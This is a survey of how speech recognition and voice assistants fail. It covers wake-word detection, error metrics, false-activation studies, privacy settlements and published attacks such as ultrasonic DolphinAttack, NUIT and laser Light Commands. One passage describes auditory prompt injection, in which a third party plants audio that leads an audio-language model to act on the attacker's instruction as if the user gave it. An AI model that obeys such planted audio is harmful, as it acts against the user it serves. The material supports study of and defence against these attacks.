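# Security and Quality Failures in Speech Recognition and Voice Assistants

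## How speech recognition works and what can go wrong

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. Recognisers produce captions, meeting minutes and clinical notes. They are also the front end of voice assistants, products such as Alexa, Siri and Gemini that listen for speech, interpret it and act on it. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) dates the start of speech recognition research to the 1950s. Hidden Markov models, a statistical method, led the field from the 1980s until neural networks overtook them. Siri shipped with the iPhone 4S in 2011.

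Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. By 2021, it was in more than 100 million households (Li, Kim and Sy, 2021, *A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces*). Its successor, Alexa+, is now free to every Amazon Prime member on Echo devices, tablets, the phone app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Apple has also rebuilt Siri, but the new version is available only on newer devices (Christoffel, 2026, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*).

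A voice assistant may do something its owner never asked for because of a quality failure or a security failure. A quality failure is an ordinary mistake, caused for example by a noisy room or an accent that was rare in the training data. In a security failure, an attacker chooses or alters a sound to make the system respond incorrectly.

### From microphone to action

When someone says "Hey Siri, open the front door," the microphone converts changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage at fixed intervals. The version of Siri that Apple described in 2017 took 16,000 of these measurements, called samples, per second. Samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, which is 8,000 hertz here, so a filter must remove higher frequencies before conversion. Otherwise, they appear in the recording as false lower frequencies.

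Distance, echo and background noise all degrade the signal at this stage, as does software that cuts off the beginning or end of an utterance. Attackers can also exploit the fact that every later stage works from the samples alone. The system treats anything that moves the microphone's voltage in the pattern of speech as speech, whether or not anyone nearby could hear it.

Most of the time the samples lead nowhere. A small detector checks them for the wake word, the phrase that makes an assistant start listening for a command, and the rest of the system stays idle until it finds one. Apple's detector cut the sound into frames of about a hundredth of a second and passed some twenty frames at a time to a small neural network, which assigned a probability to each of about twenty classes of speech sound. A scoring rule then rewarded the right sounds in the right order:

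$$F_{i,t} = \max\{\, s_i + F_{i,t-1},\; m_{i-1} + F_{i-1,t-1} \,\} + q_{i,t}$$

Here $q_{i,t}$ is the network's log score for the $i$-th sound of the phrase at time $t$, and $F_{i,t}$ is the best running total for reaching that sound by time $t$. From one frame to the next, the speaker either stays on the same sound, which adds the adjustment $s_i$, or moves on from the previous sound, which adds $m_{i-1}$. The rule keeps the higher total. The phone wakes once the total for the last sound passes a threshold.

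A lower threshold catches more genuine calls and more false ones. Apple measured false accepts as a number per hour and false rejects as the share of real attempts that fail. To estimate false-accept rates as low as one a week, its engineers needed thousands of hours of recordings in which nobody says the phrase. They also used several checks in sequence. A network with five layers of 32 units ran on a low-power chip, and a detection there started a larger one, with five layers of 192 units, on the main processor. Another check compared the voice with phrases that the owner had recorded. Finally, the main recogniser, on Apple's servers, sent the phone back to sleep if the words were something like "Hey Seriously".

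In a later description, from the time of iOS 17, Apple still lists three sources of unintended activation: the owner says something similar to the wake word ("seriously"), another person says the wake word, or another person says something similar ("cereal"). The engineers also found that a speech recogniser used to check for the wake word sometimes detects one that nobody said, because wake words dominate its training data. Apple therefore added one check that uses only the acoustics and another that uses the number of competing transcriptions.

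*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) exposed smart speakers to television shows, read speech and other recordings, and counted 99 accidental activations for "Alexa", 77 for "Computer", 57 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo". A car horn in *The Simpsons* set off a speaker, but a collection of pure noise set off none, so speech that resembles the wake word seems to be the main cause. Both the wake-word check on the device and the one in the cloud made mistakes. An attacker needs only a sound that passes the same checks. Checking for the owner's voice makes this harder on a personal phone but helps much less on a living-room speaker, which also has to answer guests.

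After the wake word, the recogniser computes acoustic features, a compact description of how much energy each frequency band carries from moment to moment. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, measures 80 bands over windows of 25 milliseconds, with a new window every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). This reduces one second of sound from 16,000 samples to about 100 columns of 80 numbers. Because fine detail of the waveform is lost, two recordings that a person can easily tell apart may have similar features, and a recogniser may detect words in a sound that people hear as noise.

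The recognition model turns the features into text. It can drop, swap or add words, and an attacker who controls the sound can try to choose these errors. Interpretation software then has to identify the requested action (open) and its object (the front door). A small recognition error can do a lot of harm at this step. *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "depart at fifteen" becoming "depart at fifty", where one wrong word changes the departure time.

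When voice assistants interpret a request, they can now use more of what is on a person's device than they could in 2017. Apple's new Siri has a component called the System Orchestrator, which decides what a request requires. It can draw on an index of the user's personal content, whatever is on the screen, and a toolbox of actions inside apps, as Luis A. explains in *Apple quiere dejarlo claro* (2026). Amazon has moved in the same direction with new developer tools that include smart-home controls, connections to outside services and a wallet for purchases by voice, according to iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026). In their 2023 survey, Li and colleagues already listed bank transfers, purchases and faked messages asking relatives for money as plausible threats. A mistake that wastes a few seconds when the request is for a song may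 be hard to undo when it involves a payment or a door lock, unless the product asks for confirmation first.

### Three model designs

Speech recognition models are sequential, meaning they process or produce a sequence step by step, so earlier steps affect later ones. How many later steps a mistake affects depends on the model's design.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) takes in the features in order and carries a hidden state from each time step to the next. The hidden state is the list of numbers in which the network keeps what it has processed so far. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Cruiser*, write a single step as

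$$(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the current slice of input, $s_i$ is the hidden state before that slice, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ is the function that the network learned in training. The state starts as a list of zeros. The first slice, $x_0$, produces $s_1$. The next step combines $s_1$ with $x_1$ to produce $s_2$, and the output $y_2$ comes from $s_2$ and $x_2$. So $y_2$ depends on all three slices, and a cough during $x_0$ can change a letter at $y_2$ even though the sound at that moment was clean.

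Whether the disturbance fades depends on $f$. In a toy network whose state is one number, with $s_{i+1} = a s_i + x_i$, an error of size $d$ in the state becomes $a^{10}d$ after ten steps. That is about 35% of the original error if $a$ is 0.9, and about 0.1% if $a$ is 0.5. Real recognisers have hidden states made up of many numbers and non-linear updates, so an error can fade, persist or grow. Researchers developed two common variants, LSTM and GRU networks, because basic recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. These variants retain information, including errors, better than basic networks do.

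Recognisers of this kind often pass the network's output to a separate language model, which replaces unlikely spellings with likely ones. This corrects many early errors, but it can also turn an unusual surname into a common word. Du and colleagues used the network's hidden states, which record how it processed an utterance, to build state-machine models for testing.

Whisper has a different design, the encoder-decoder transformer. A transformer is a network that uses learned weights to relate the positions in a sequence to one another. Whisper's encoder processes up to 30 seconds of features at once, and its decoder then writes the transcript in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If $A$ stands for the audio and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the tokens, the model computes

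$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid A) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}, A)$$

Each token depends on the sound and on the text so far. Once the decoder has written "open the front", the text alone makes "door" likely, which helps if a clattering dish obscures the end of the sentence. If the decoder has written "open the font" instead, "door" becomes less likely. The first tokens affect the output even more, because they set the language and determine whether the system transcribes or translates.

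OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) notes that these transcripts were not guaranteed to be accurate, but the quantity and variety of the data made up for much of that. Whisper's output still depends on earlier text. It transcribes long recordings in 30-second windows, using its own predicted timestamps to decide where the next window starts, and it can use the previous window's text as context. Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcription in one window may harm those that follow.

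In tests by Whisper's developers, adding the previous text as context lowered the average across seven collections of long recordings from 10.2 to 10.0 errors per hundred words. But it raised the error rate from 4.61 to 6.16 on one of the seven, a set of jargon-heavy clips from a late-night television show. Whisper can also get stuck repeating itself or produce text unrelated to the recording.

An audio-language model is a large language model that takes sound as input directly and can often use tools such as web search or email. Older voice interfaces to language models were cascades, in which a recogniser produced text, a language model answered it, and a synthesiser read the answer aloud. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how newer systems merge these steps. Some convert sound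 into discrete tokens and add them to the language model's vocabulary. Others use an adapter, a small network that projects acoustic features into the same numerical space as text, and a few combine the two methods. The design has reached consumer devices. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that one of Apple's 2026 models, AFM 3 Core Advanced, accepts text, images and speech and generates text and speech.

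A cascade produces a transcript that people can inspect, but an end-to-end model may go from sound to an answer or action without one. It still generates its response token by token, so an early misreading affects the rest of the answer and, through the conversation history, later answers. Chen and colleagues exploit this in their attack, using audio that makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its own response and then act on it as if it came from the user.

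Another difficulty is that an audio-language model can receive sound as an instruction ("summarise this meeting") or as data (the recording of the meeting), and the boundary between the two is blurred. A system that only transcribes does not have this problem, because it writes down a spoken order in the recording like any other sentence.

### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER), the usual measure of a recogniser's accuracy, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

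$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the speaker says "open the front door" and the recogniser outputs "open a front door now", the best alignment has one substitution ("a" for "the"), one insertion ("now") and no deletions. The speaker said four words, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 50%. Insertions add to the error count but not to the divisor, so a recogniser that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

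A speech recognition system can get half the words in a command wrong and still open the door, but a single wrong word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding" and a transcript that has "isn't" instead of "is". That is one error in five words, or a word error rate of 20%. Replacing "extra" with "more" would give the same rate but wouldn't matter to a doctor.

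Ellis and colleagues gave two clinicians 298 patient utterances from 42 consultations, each with its faulty transcript, and asked whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate corresponded poorly to their ratings. Measures that compare meaning did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The clinicians agreed on only 79% of cases before they met to settle their differences, mostly because the line between no impact and minimal impact is hard to draw. The study is good evidence that error counts are a poor measure of harm. However, the sample excluded perfect transcripts and included extra bad ones, with an average error rate of about 50%, so it can't show how often patients are at risk.

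Word error rate also counts as errors differences that nobody would call errors, such as "you're" for "you are". When Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and formatting before counting, the rate on several datasets fell by up to half. Lu and colleagues still described the metric as the de facto standard in October 2026. Their alternative grades an error by whether it changes only the expression, what a reader takes from the sentence, or the eventual outcome. The grades come partly from a language model's judgments, so they can reflect that model's mistakes. Word error rate remains in use because it is inexpensive, repeatable and easy to compare across systems, and most published accuracy figures use it.

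Word error rate is a poor measure of security. A recogniser can make only two errors per hundred words in ordinary use and still output an attacker's sentence every time someone plays the attacker's audio file. Attack researchers therefore usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the machine produced the words or action the attacker wanted.

### Attackers and evidence

Adversarial audio is sound designed to make a speech recognition system output something different from what a person hears. The listener may notice music, a faint hiss, an unrelated sentence or nothing at all. How hard such audio is to make depends largely on what the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small changes to the sound push the output towards a chosen text. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the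 parameters and has to learn from the system's responses or work on a substitute model.

Substitute models are useful to attackers because adversarial audio made for one model can also work against another, which is called transfer. Keeping a model secret therefore protects it less if its maker has published a closely related one. Chen and colleagues justify assuming white-box access partly on the grounds that many companies openly release their audio-language models or near variants of them.

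How the sound reaches the system matters as much. An attacker who can submit an audio file delivers every sample exactly as computed. An over-the-air attack goes through a loudspeaker and a microphone, and the room adds echo and noise that can wipe out a carefully calculated disturbance. An attack that works as a file may therefore fail when played aloud.

Attackers also differ in their relation to the user. In a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules, the attacker is usually the user and controls the whole input. In auditory prompt injection, a third party places instructions in audio, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. This attacker might tamper with a video that the victim, who has no reason to be on guard, later asks an assistant to summarise. The task is harder than a jailbreak because the attacker cannot see or change the victim's request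 and must keep the sound from arousing suspicion.

The same weakness can cause accidental failures and enable attacks. A wake-word detector that responds to "cereal" annoys users, and Li and colleagues observe that attackers could exploit such false activations. For quality failures, the useful measure is how often they happen in normal use, and to whom. An average over normal use is almost irrelevant to attacks, because an attacker looks for a rare input that works and then repeats it.

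The evidence on these failures comes from incidents, experiments and audits. An incident with real users shows that a failure can happen outside a laboratory and what harm it caused. Incidents rarely provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the times nothing goes wrong, and investigators often have to piece together the cause from logs or a company's statement. An experiment can isolate a cause and show that an attack works under stated conditions, such as a particular model, distance and noise level, but it does not show whether anyone has used the attack on a real victim. In an audit, testers run a fixed set of recordings through a product and count the errors, which is the best way to compare systems or groups of speakers. The results apply to those recordings and the version tested, and a company can replace the model behind a voice service without telling its customers.

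## Incidents with real users

In several well-known voice assistant failures, people speaking on television set off devices that belonged to strangers. They used ordinary speech and did not try to disguise the words.

### Speech from the television

On 12 April 2017, Burger King released a 15-second advertisement in which an actor said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers and Android phones near a television responded by reading out the Wikipedia entry for the Whopper, as Burger King intended. A representative said the company "saw an opportunity to do something exciting" with assistant devices and that Google had no part in the campaign, according to NDTV's *Burger King's Whopper Ad Triggered Google Home Before Google Pulled the Plug*.

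Burger King's 2017 television advertisement, which deliberately activated Google Home, stopped working in less than three hours. Google Home still answered a person who asked the advertisement's question, so Google had apparently blocked the sound of the clip rather than the words, according to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017). Google did the same for its own commercials. Its Super Bowl advertisement had also set off speakers, seemingly by accident. Burger King got around the block that evening by airing slightly different versions, Fortune (2017) reported.

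Amazon uses a similar method, called acoustic fingerprinting, which compares incoming sound with a stored description of a known recording. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, a study mostly by researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, reports 50 fingerprints on a first-generation Echo. Amazon sent about 40 new ones each week, mostly for current ads for its own products, and kept a larger set on its servers. If the wake word is spoken on live television, Amazon's servers detect many identical activations at once and signal the devices to stop. A fingerprint can only block a recording that someone has already registered, which probably explains why Burger King's new versions worked.

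Fortune called the advertisement a hack. It was a simple black-box attack in which an outsider made other people's devices act without their consent. The harm was small because the command only made the devices read from Wikipedia. The advertiser didn't control the answer, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

Three months earlier, a television programme had set off speakers by accident. A six-year-old in Texas had asked her parents' Echo for a dollhouse and received a $160 dollhouse and four pounds of sugar cookies. When the San Diego station CW6 covered the story, the presenter Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Some viewers' Echo devices then tried to order dollhouses too, according to Fox News' *TV news report prompts viewers' Amazon Echo devices to order unwanted dollhouses* (2017).

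Later versions of the story included claims that the evidence doesn't support. The headline of The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) turned Patton's remark into a direct command. The fact-checking site Snopes collected versions of the story, some with several dozen unwanted orders and others with hundreds. GOOD wrote that it was unclear how many purchases went through, if any did. The reports support the claim that a broadcast woke speakers and started orders, but not that any viewer received a dollhouse. Patton's words weren't a command, so Alexa must have treated "ordered" as "order" or ignored the difference.

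### The conversation sent from Portland

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the station KIRO-TV that one of her husband's employees had contacted the family because he thought someone had hacked their device. He had received an audio file of them discussing hardwood floors, as DW's *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation* (2018) recounts. Amazon confirmed that the family's Echo had recorded and sent the conversation. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* reproduces the company's explanation, which has four steps:

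1. A word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke up.
2. Alexa interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?" and matched the background conversation to a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa asked aloud whether that name was right and interpreted more background conversation as "right".

Amazon called this string of events unlikely and said it was looking for ways to make it even less likely. But each of the four mistakes probably made the next one easier, which would make the sequence less rare than four independent mistakes. Once the software expected a name, it could match the conversation against a limited list of contacts, and once it expected a confirmation, a single misheard word was enough.

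Rare failures can still occur regularly when many devices are in use. By January 2019, Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. As a hypothetical example, if each device woke by mistake once a month and one in a million of those activations sent a message, about 100 messages would be sent by mistake each month.

The sequence of events comes from Amazon, which, as Ars Technica noted, didn't explain the many spoken prompts. Amazon says the Echo asked two questions aloud while people were talking nearby, yet the family learned about the recording from the man who received it. A spoken confirmation protects users only if they hear it and realise what it is about.

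### How often speakers wake by mistake

To measure how common such activations are, two research teams played recorded speech to commercial speakers. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played seven speakers 134 hours of Netflix series with just over a million words of dialogue. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, and a camera recorded when each speaker's light came on. They counted an activation as false if the subtitles around that moment didn't contain the exact wake word.

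In the American tests, a speaker with Microsoft's Cortana had the most false activations, with 54, compared with 53 for an Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" and 51 for Apple's HomePod. An activation that happened in both rounds counts only once in these totals, so 54 is equivalent to one false activation every two and a half to five hours of television. The study's often-quoted figure of 0.95 per hour is a peak, which one Echo Dot reached during the series *Riverdale*.

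Most false activations lasted only a few seconds, but one in ten on the HomePod lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. Spanish dialogue, heavy accents, singing and quiet speech were common triggers. Dubois and colleagues suspect that people who don't speak English clearly, or who sit far from the smart speaker, face a higher risk, but they couldn't isolate the cause with their study design.

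The Bochum team used a wider range of English material, with 312 hours of television series, newscasts and speech datasets. It placed eleven smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor on each. The team replayed every suspected trigger ten times to confirm it and discarded triggers that contained the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

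The team counted 99 false activations for "Alexa", about one every three hours of material. Cortana had one every hour and a half, Google Home one every 20 hours and the HomePod one every 39 hours. The totals in the study's text and table differ slightly, and the table's figure for Google would give one every 14 hours. Triggers included "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". The team found no noteworthy difference between male and female voices.

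In both studies, false activations occurred regularly and Cortana had the most. But the HomePod was among the worst speakers in one study and the best in the other. Different counting rules may be part of the reason. Dubois and colleagues counted activations that happened only once, while the Bochum team required each one to recur on replay, and HomePod triggers recurred less reliably than those of Amazon and Google speakers. The material and software versions also differed, so neither study alone is a safe basis for ranking products.

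The same sound doesn't always activate a voice assistant. In the tests by Dubois and colleagues, most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repetitions. The loudspeaker and microphone add slightly different noise each time, and the detector divides the sound into frames at slightly different points. If a sound is close to the detection threshold, these small differences can determine whether the assistant activates.

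Both teams tested devices in 2019 and 2020, so their rates may not hold for current products. Even within that period, some sounds that regularly set off Echo Dots in November 2019 rarely did so in February 2020.

### Missed calls and false ones

Manufacturers can't simply raise the detection threshold, because a higher threshold also rejects genuine wake words. The Echo that the Bochum team took apart gave each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1 and woke above 0.57. It treated scores from 0.1 to 0.57 as near misses and sent no audio. During music or a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the extra sound lowers the score of a genuine "Alexa".

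No threshold perfectly separates genuine calls from ordinary speech. A mumbled "Alexa" from the next room may score lower than a clear "a lesson" on television. Smart speakers also pick up far more ordinary speech than genuine calls, so even a tiny error rate leads to many false activations.

Suppose a household says its speaker's wake word 20 times a day, and the microphone also picks up 20,000 other phrases. If the detector misses 5% of the wake words and wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the other phrases, there will be one missed wake word and two false activations a day. A stricter threshold might accept only one phrase in 40,000 but miss 15% of the wake words. False activations would fall to one every two days, while missed wake words would rise to three a day. These figures are hypothetical, but manufacturers do face this trade-off. They have a commercial reason to favour the first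 setting, because owners notice when a speaker fails to respond but may not notice when it activates for a few seconds.

A better wake word can reduce both kinds of error. The Bochum team played 50,000 English words in ten synthetic voices and analysed the triggers that similar sounds could explain. "Computer" had 75 of these, "Alexa" 52, "Hey Siri" seven and "OK Google" two. The team recommends two-word phrases, but the single word "Echo" had 23 triggers while "Hey Cortana" had 38, so how different a wake word sounds from common words matters too.

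To predict triggers, the researchers used a measure much like word error rate, applied to individual speech sounds:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{s \cdot S + d \cdot D + i \cdot I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of sounds someone would have to substitute, delete or insert to turn the wake word into the other phrase, and $N$ is the total number of sounds. The weights $s$, $d$ and $i$ reflect how much each change affects the detector. In the version that fitted best, an insertion counted about a sixth as much as a substitution, so extra sounds did little to stop a phrase from waking the speaker. In a test of the method, 32 of the 100 words it ranked closest to "Computer" woke the speaker. The method also found matches in transcripts of dinner parties, including "all acts of" for "Alexa" and "fresh parmesan" for "Amazon".

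A second check on a server, like the one Apple described, also helps. Amazon, Google and Microsoft used one too. Microsoft's check let through only 8 of Cortana's 197 false activations, but about half got past the checks for other wake words.

The server needs audio to make this check, so an Echo uploaded at least one to two seconds of it before the server stopped the stream. This included about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server also wrongly detected the wake word, the upload could last 10 seconds or more. The check prevents many unwanted responses, but by then the company has already received audio that nobody meant to send.

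### The recording lawsuits

Users in the United States sued Apple and Google in 2019 over this kind of recording. *Lopez v. Apple* began in August, a month after an anonymous contractor said that workers in Ireland were listening to as many as 1,000 Siri recordings a day to check their quality. The plaintiffs alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations without anyone saying "Hey Siri" and that Apple had shared recordings with third parties. Apple denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $95 million to avoid the time and cost of a trial, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*.

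The date of final approval for Apple's $95 million Siri settlement is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported the approval on 4 September 2025, but *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, by Lowey Dannenberg, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, gives 16 October. Levine's *Apple $95 Million Siri Privacy Settlement* reports that payments went out in January 2026 and averaged about $8 per device. About 2.19 million of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people filed claims. People whose payments had expired could request new ones until 3 September 2026.

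The case against Google concerned what the plaintiffs called "False Accepts". The *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California defines one as a device recording and transmitting audio to Google's servers because it detected a wake word nobody had said, so an activation counts even if the server rejects it a second later. The plaintiffs also alleged that Google used these recordings to improve its speech recognition and disclosed them to outside reviewers. Google denied all the allegations.

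A judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million Assistant privacy settlement on 13 October 2026. About 1.49 million people had filed claims, according to *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026). Buyers of Google devices could expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people who claimed over recorded conversations could expect about $2 to $10. As of 19 October, payments could not begin until the court entered a judgment.

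A settlement establishes that a company agreed to pay and that class members who didn't opt out gave up their claims, but not that the company broke the law. The notice in the Google case states that the court did not decide who was right. Before the settlement, the court had allowed device buyers to sue as a group but had refused to let users with falsely triggered recordings do so. The complaint had also survived three rounds of motions to dismiss, which means only that the remaining allegations could support a legal claim if true.

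The claim numbers also do not measure how often the devices failed. Google customers could file a claim just for having bought a device. Siri claimants had to swear that they had experienced an unintended activation, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained, but they were recalling events from as far back as 2014 and stood to gain money. Many people who were recorded unintentionally may never have known, or may not have thought a few dollars was worth filling out a form. The laboratory counts are much better evidence that false activations happen. The lawsuits also raised a dispute about what the companies did with the recordings, which the settlements left unresolved.

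### Hidden audio and crime

None of these incidents involved a sound that people couldn't hear or understand. Dubois and colleagues also found no evidence of malicious triggers in their tests, but they played Netflix series, where a criminal would be unlikely to plant one. They warn that a commercial or a YouTube video could use a phrase that resembles a wake word to issue commands without the owner suspecting anything. Other researchers have controlled assistants with ultrasound and lasers in experiments. These incidents don't show whether criminals have done anything similar to the public.

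Such attacks would probably be impractical. An attacker has to wake the device, get a command recognised and, for some actions, pass a confirmation, all in a room with unknown noise and echo. Accidental triggers are unreliable, although a sound designed for the purpose could work more often. The reward is also uncertain, because many commands only play music or read out information, and a fraudulent purchase leaves an order and a payment that the victim can dispute.

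Alternatively, attacks may have happened without the victims noticing. The Portland family didn't know that their Echo had sent a message until the recipient contacted them. A speaker's light may come on for only a second or two. The Bochum team cites a survey of 116 smart speaker users in which almost half didn't know that the company stored their recordings, and only a few had ever deleted any.

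But an attack that a victim doesn't notice can still leave a record. Amazon's and Google's activation logs matched the camera footage for more than 96% of the false activations that Dubois and colleagues detected on the companies' speakers. A hidden command would probably appear in the log too, although an owner who found it might mistake it for another false activation. Apple gave users no access to their recordings at the time of the Bochum study, so its customers would have had less evidence of an attack.

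Companies could also detect a mass attack more easily than an attack on a single household. Burger King's advertisement reached so many homes that Google blocked it within hours, and Amazon's servers check for many devices waking to the same sound at once. A hidden command in a popular broadcast could be noticed in the same way, so a lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that no such attack had succeeded. It would be very weak evidence against an attack on a single household, which would cause no spike in activity on a company's servers and might look to the owner like an ordinary mistake by the device.

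## Commands people cannot hear: ultrasound and laser light

Since 2017, researchers have sent hidden commands to voice assistants with laser light and with ultrasound, which is sound above the 20,000 hertz (20 kHz) limit of human hearing. These attacks exploit the microphone rather than the recognition model. The microphone produces a signal that closely resembles speech, and the model transcribes it correctly, so making the model more accurate does not prevent the attacks.

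### How ultrasound becomes speech

A perfect microphone would produce a voltage exactly proportional to the sound pressure. Real microphones and their amplifiers come close to this for audible sound but distort strong ultrasound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, modelled the distortion with a squared term:

$$s_{\text{out}}(t) = A\,v(t) + B\,v(t)^2$$

Here $v(t)$ is the incoming sound, $A$ is the ordinary gain and $B$ is the gain of the squared term. The attacker plays a steady ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, and makes its strength follow the waveform of a spoken command, $m(t)$. AM radio works the same way. If the carrier has frequency $f_c$, the sound is

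$$v(t) = (1 + m(t))\cos(2\pi f_c t)$$

Because $\cos^2 x = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos 2x)$, the squared term becomes

$$B\,v(t)^2 = \frac{B}{2}\left(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\right)\left(1 + \cos(4\pi f_c t)\right)$$

A filter after the amplifier removes the ultrasonic frequencies. That eliminates all of $A\,v(t)$ and everything multiplied by $\cos(4\pi f_c t)$, and leaves

$$\frac{B}{2}\left(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\right)$$

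The middle part equals $B\,m(t)$, which is the attacker's speech. The constant carries no sound, and $m(t)^2$ is a weaker distortion of the speech.

Suppose the "speech" is a single 1 kHz tone and the carrier is at 30 kHz. The sound in the room then consists of three inaudible tones, at 29, 30 and 31 kHz. Squaring multiplies these tones together, and the product of two tones contains tones at the sum and difference of their frequencies. The sums are around 60 kHz, so the filter removes them. The differences are 1 kHz (30 − 29 and 31 − 30) and 2 kHz (31 − 29). The microphone's output therefore contains a 1 kHz tone of strength $B$ and a 2 kHz tone a quarter as strong, neither of which was in the room.

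The filter that prevents false low frequencies in sampling can't stop this, because the audible tone already exists when the signal reaches it.

The squared term also keeps the range short. If the ultrasound arrives at half the strength, the recovered speech is only a quarter as strong. Air also absorbs ultrasound much more than it absorbs ordinary speech.

### What DolphinAttack controlled

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and Cortana. They used inaudible commands to start a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switch a phone to airplane mode and manipulate the navigation system of an Audi. An Echo recognised "open the back door". The team counted a command as successful only if the device recognised every word correctly.

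The greatest distance at which a device responded was 175 cm, for an iPhone 4s. The Echo responded at up to 165 cm, the other iPhones at 30 cm or less and the Audi at 10 cm. The iPhone 6 Plus woke at 2 cm but recognised no commands. The distance varied widely among phones running the same assistant, which suggests that the microphone and its circuits are the main factor.

These tests favoured the attacker, with laboratory equipment pointed straight at the microphone in a fairly quiet room. With background noise added, an Apple Watch obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time at office levels, 80% of the time at café levels and 30% at street levels. A portable version of the attack worked from 2 cm, or 27 cm with an amplifier, so in 2017 an attacker had to get very close to most phones.

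*Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), by Song and Mittal, reported the same effect independently. Their attack worked every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% of the time on an Echo at 2 metres.

### Longer range and ordinary speakers

An attacker can't extend the range simply by turning up the volume, because loudspeakers also distort strong ultrasound and start to play the hidden command audibly. According to Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), the attack in Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* had a longer range but was partly audible.

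Roy and colleagues got around this by splitting the command across many small speakers. Each played only a narrow slice of the speech frequencies, so the distortion from any one speaker fell mostly below 50 hertz, where people hear poorly. The slices combined only at the victim's microphone. With 61 speakers, the team woke an Echo half the time from 24 feet (about 7 metres) and reached 30 feet with a Samsung phone. The leaked sound stayed 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing. The attack worked through an open window but failed when doors and windows were closed.

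Special speakers are conspicuous, and someone has to bring them near the victim. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu instead used the victim's own speaker, which could play the hidden command from an app, a website or a video. Ordinary speakers reach only about 22 kHz, and people hear little above 16 kHz, so the attacker has a band 6 kHz wide. The DolphinAttack signal is too wide for this band because the speech appears on both sides of the carrier, like the tones at 29 and 31 kHz in the example. Xia and colleagues sent only one side. In the example, this would leave the tones at 30 and 31 kHz, which still differ by 1 kHz, so the microphone recovers the speech.

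This attack can target the device that plays the sound or another one nearby. Targeting the device that plays the sound is harder, because assistants mute or turn down their own speaker once they detect the wake word, which leaves little time for the command. People are also more likely to hear this sound than true ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues avoided the range from 18 to 20 kHz because children can hear it, and the band that Xia and colleagues used starts below 18 kHz.

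### Laser light

Light travels much further than ultrasound and passes through windows. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) aimed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the laser's brightness to match the waveform of a spoken command. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as it does for sound, across the whole audible range.

To find out why, the team opened a microphone and lit its parts one at a time. Light on the chip produced the strongest signal. It generates a current that the circuit processes as if it came from the diaphragm, the thin membrane that moves with sound. After the researchers covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light aimed at it had no effect, but light aimed at the diaphragm still did. They concluded that light also acts in a second way, probably by making the diaphragm vibrate.

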